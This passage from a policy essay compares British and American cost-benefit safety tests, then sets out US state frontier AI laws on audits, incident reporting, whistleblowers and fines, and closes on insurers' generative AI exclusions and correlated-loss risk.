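where DF is a disproportion factor greater than one. The courts have never fixed its size. HSE describes rules of thumb that its inspectors use: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. A measure that cost £12 million and prevented £5 million of harm would fail an American cost-benefit test. In Britain a firm would have to adopt it if the risk fell on workers and the inspector used a factor of 3.

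Positive train control, whose costs were about 20 times its benefits, would fail even with a factor of 10. The child-seat requirement would fail with any factor, because the FAA expected it to increase deaths.

The British test can require less spending than the American one, despite sounding stricter, because it starts from a lower value of life. HSE assigns £2,264,000 to a death at work, or about $2.9 million at an assumed $1.30 to the pound. Multiplying by 3 gives $8.8 million, which is below the American $14.2 million. Multiplying by 10 gives about $29 million, which is above it.

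These values are partly political choices. In 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026) issued guidance that valued a child's life at twice an adult's. PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth* puts the child's value at up to about $26 million. The commission withdrew the guidance in February 2026, partly because doubling the figure could look like a way to inflate benefits and justify rules it already wanted.

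A more important feature of the British system for costly assurance is that HSE starts from established good practice and does not let a firm use a cost-benefit calculation to undermine it. Once an industry has adopted a demanding method, a company cannot drop it just by showing that its costs slightly exceed its benefits. This protects methods whose benefits are real but hard to measure, such as tests for rare failures, but it can also preserve methods that no longer help. It offers little support to methods that have never become common, including most AI assurance methods.

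### State laws on frontier AI

US states have begun to turn some voluntary AI practices into legal duties. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow at the start of 2027. The main duties in all three apply to "large frontier developers", companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with very large amounts of computing (10^26 arithmetic operations in California's law).

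These companies must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and they must report serious incidents to the state. In Illinois they must also review the framework every year and publish any important change, with their reasons, within 30 days, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). When they release a new or substantially changed frontier model, they must summarise their risk assessments and say to what extent outside evaluators took part.

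| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Private lawsuits under the act | Not expressly barred | Barred | Barred |

Much of the table comes from law firms' comparisons. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) covers audits and whistleblowers, and Wilson Sonsini covers lawsuits. Illinois gives employees the most help in raising concerns. Developers there must run an anonymous reporting channel and give employees monthly updates on their reports.

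The Illinois audit is the first of its kind in the United States. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer must publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the audit report, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The auditor must also get access to all necessary materials (DLA Piper, 2026). This requirement removes a weakness of today's voluntary testing, in which evaluators depend on the developer's goodwill for access. But the developer still chooses and pays its auditor, and may prefer one who is easy to satisfy.

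Latham & Watkins describe the auditor's task as deciding whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* links the audit to the act's framework requirements. An auditor can therefore find that a company kept its promises without finding that its models are safe, and modest promises are easier to keep. If Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause while this law was in force, the law would have required it to publish the change and its reasons, but not to pause.

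The penalties are also small for companies of this size. Fines in New York reach $1 million for a first violation, and Gadget Review's *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois* puts the Illinois figure at $3 million. If a new model would bring in an extra $100 million a month, a one-day delay would cost more than either fine. A developer that cared only about the fine would pay it rather than postpone a release to finish a test. Most developers will probably comply anyway, because publishing documents costs little and being caught in a violation would alarm customers and investors, but the law is least reliable for the most expensive requirements.

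Other governments may follow Illinois. According to DLA Piper, two members of Congress, one from each party, have released a draft bill under which the federal government would license the organisations that audit large developers. Virginia has ordered a study of a similar scheme.

### Who can afford to comply

A yearly audit is a fixed cost, so it takes a larger share of revenue at small firms. An audit costing $1 million, the low end of Brundage and colleagues' estimate for a more thorough one, would take 20 per cent of revenue at a start-up that earns $5 million a year. The share would be 0.2 per cent at a company that earns $500 million and 0.002 per cent at one that earns $50 billion. Lawyers, incident-reporting systems and staff to answer the auditor's questions would add to the cost. Large companies might welcome a rule requiring audits, because it could keep new competitors out.

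The revenue threshold removes most of this objection because the start-up pays nothing. A company that has just crossed the threshold pays a larger share than the biggest developers, but 0.2 per cent is unlikely to decide whether it survives. Gadget Review reports that OpenAI backed the Illinois bill while industry trade groups opposed it. OpenAI's support fits the theory that large firms gain from regulation, but also a sincere wish for common rules, and the threshold weakens the first explanation.

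One drawback of the threshold is that revenue is a poor measure of danger. A small company could release a powerful open-weight model, earn almost nothing from it and not have to be audited. If the price of computing keeps falling, more companies will be able to train such models long before they earn $500 million. A threshold based only on a model's capabilities would match the danger more closely, but someone would first have to pay for tests to measure those capabilities.

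An expensive enough rule could also push users towards untested models, much as higher airfares would lead families to drive instead of fly. This seems unlikely at current audit prices, but it would become a more serious concern if a law required something like an eight-week laboratory trial before every release.

### What insurers exclude

Since the Illinois and New York laws bar private suits brought under them, anyone harmed by an AI system has to rely on older law, such as negligence. The Intelligence Council (2026), in *Chubb Is Excluding the Risk Its Own CEO Says AI Will Solve*, counts more than 700 lawsuits over generative AI in the United States, with filings up 137 per cent in a year. Many of these may concern matters other than safety, such as copyright, so the total is weak evidence of how often AI developers pay for accidents.

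Insurers have mostly responded by limiting what they cover. Many US insurers use standard policy wording from Verisk, which in January 2026 introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from commercial general liability policies. Businesses buy these policies to cover injuries to other people and damage to their property. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the definition of generative AI, which covers any trained system that can create content or responses, including text, images and code. The broadest clause excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, a category that includes libel.

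By July more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use these clauses, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). At least six large insurers have filed their own exclusions. But insurers do not have to use the clauses, and a business's cyber, technology errors or directors' liability policies may still cover some AI losses (Jones Day, 2026). Fenwick finds that some insurers now explicitly offer AI cover, although exclusions are more common. Two specialist agencies at Lloyd's of London sell cover that other insurers have dropped. When businesses renew their policies, they can also expect more detailed questions about how they use AI.

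Insurers have reason to be wary of AI accidents even when each loss is small, because one fault can cause many losses at once. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a $1 million AI accident. If the accidents are independent, the insurer expects ten claims a year and will almost never get more than 20. But if all the customers use the same AI model, and the accidents come from a fault that affects them all at once (a common-cause failure), the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in a rare bad year. The average is $10 million a year in both cases, but in the second the insurer has to keep $10 billion available or risk bankruptcy.

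Excluding AI from insurance cover does not necessarily make it less safe. A bank that loses its cover has to pay for its chatbot's mistakes itself, so it has more reason to test the chatbot or choose a better one. A small business with few assets may just take the risk, and the people it harms may then get no compensation. But without cover, nobody gets an insurance discount for good safety work, and such discounts are the main way insurance could help pay for assurance.

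Insurers could offer such discounts if they had better evidence of which developers and users were careful. The Illinois audits might provide some of this evidence from 2028. The public summaries will probably be too general for setting premiums, but an insurer could require a developer to share the full report as a condition of cover.
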